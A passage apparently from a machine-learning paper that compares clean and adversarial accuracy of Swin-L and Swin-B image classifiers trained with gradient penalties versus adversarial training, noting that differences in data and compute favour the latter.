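Swin-L is more accurate than the smaller Swin-B on both clean and attacked images. But ordinary training also benefits from the extra size, so the loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training shrinks by only 0.4 points. The gradient-penalised Swin-B is about a point more accurate on clean images than the published adversarially trained network of the same size, but 4.6 points less robust. An adversarially trained Swin-L beats the gradient-penalised Swin-B on both measures, but needs more computation to run.

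These comparisons favour adversarial training partly because it has had far more data and computation. Generated images might also help a gradient penalty or LLR, especially if overfitting causes much of the loss in clean accuracy. No one appears to have trained a penalised network on the same 300 million images, or to have trained a Swin-L with a gradient penalty.
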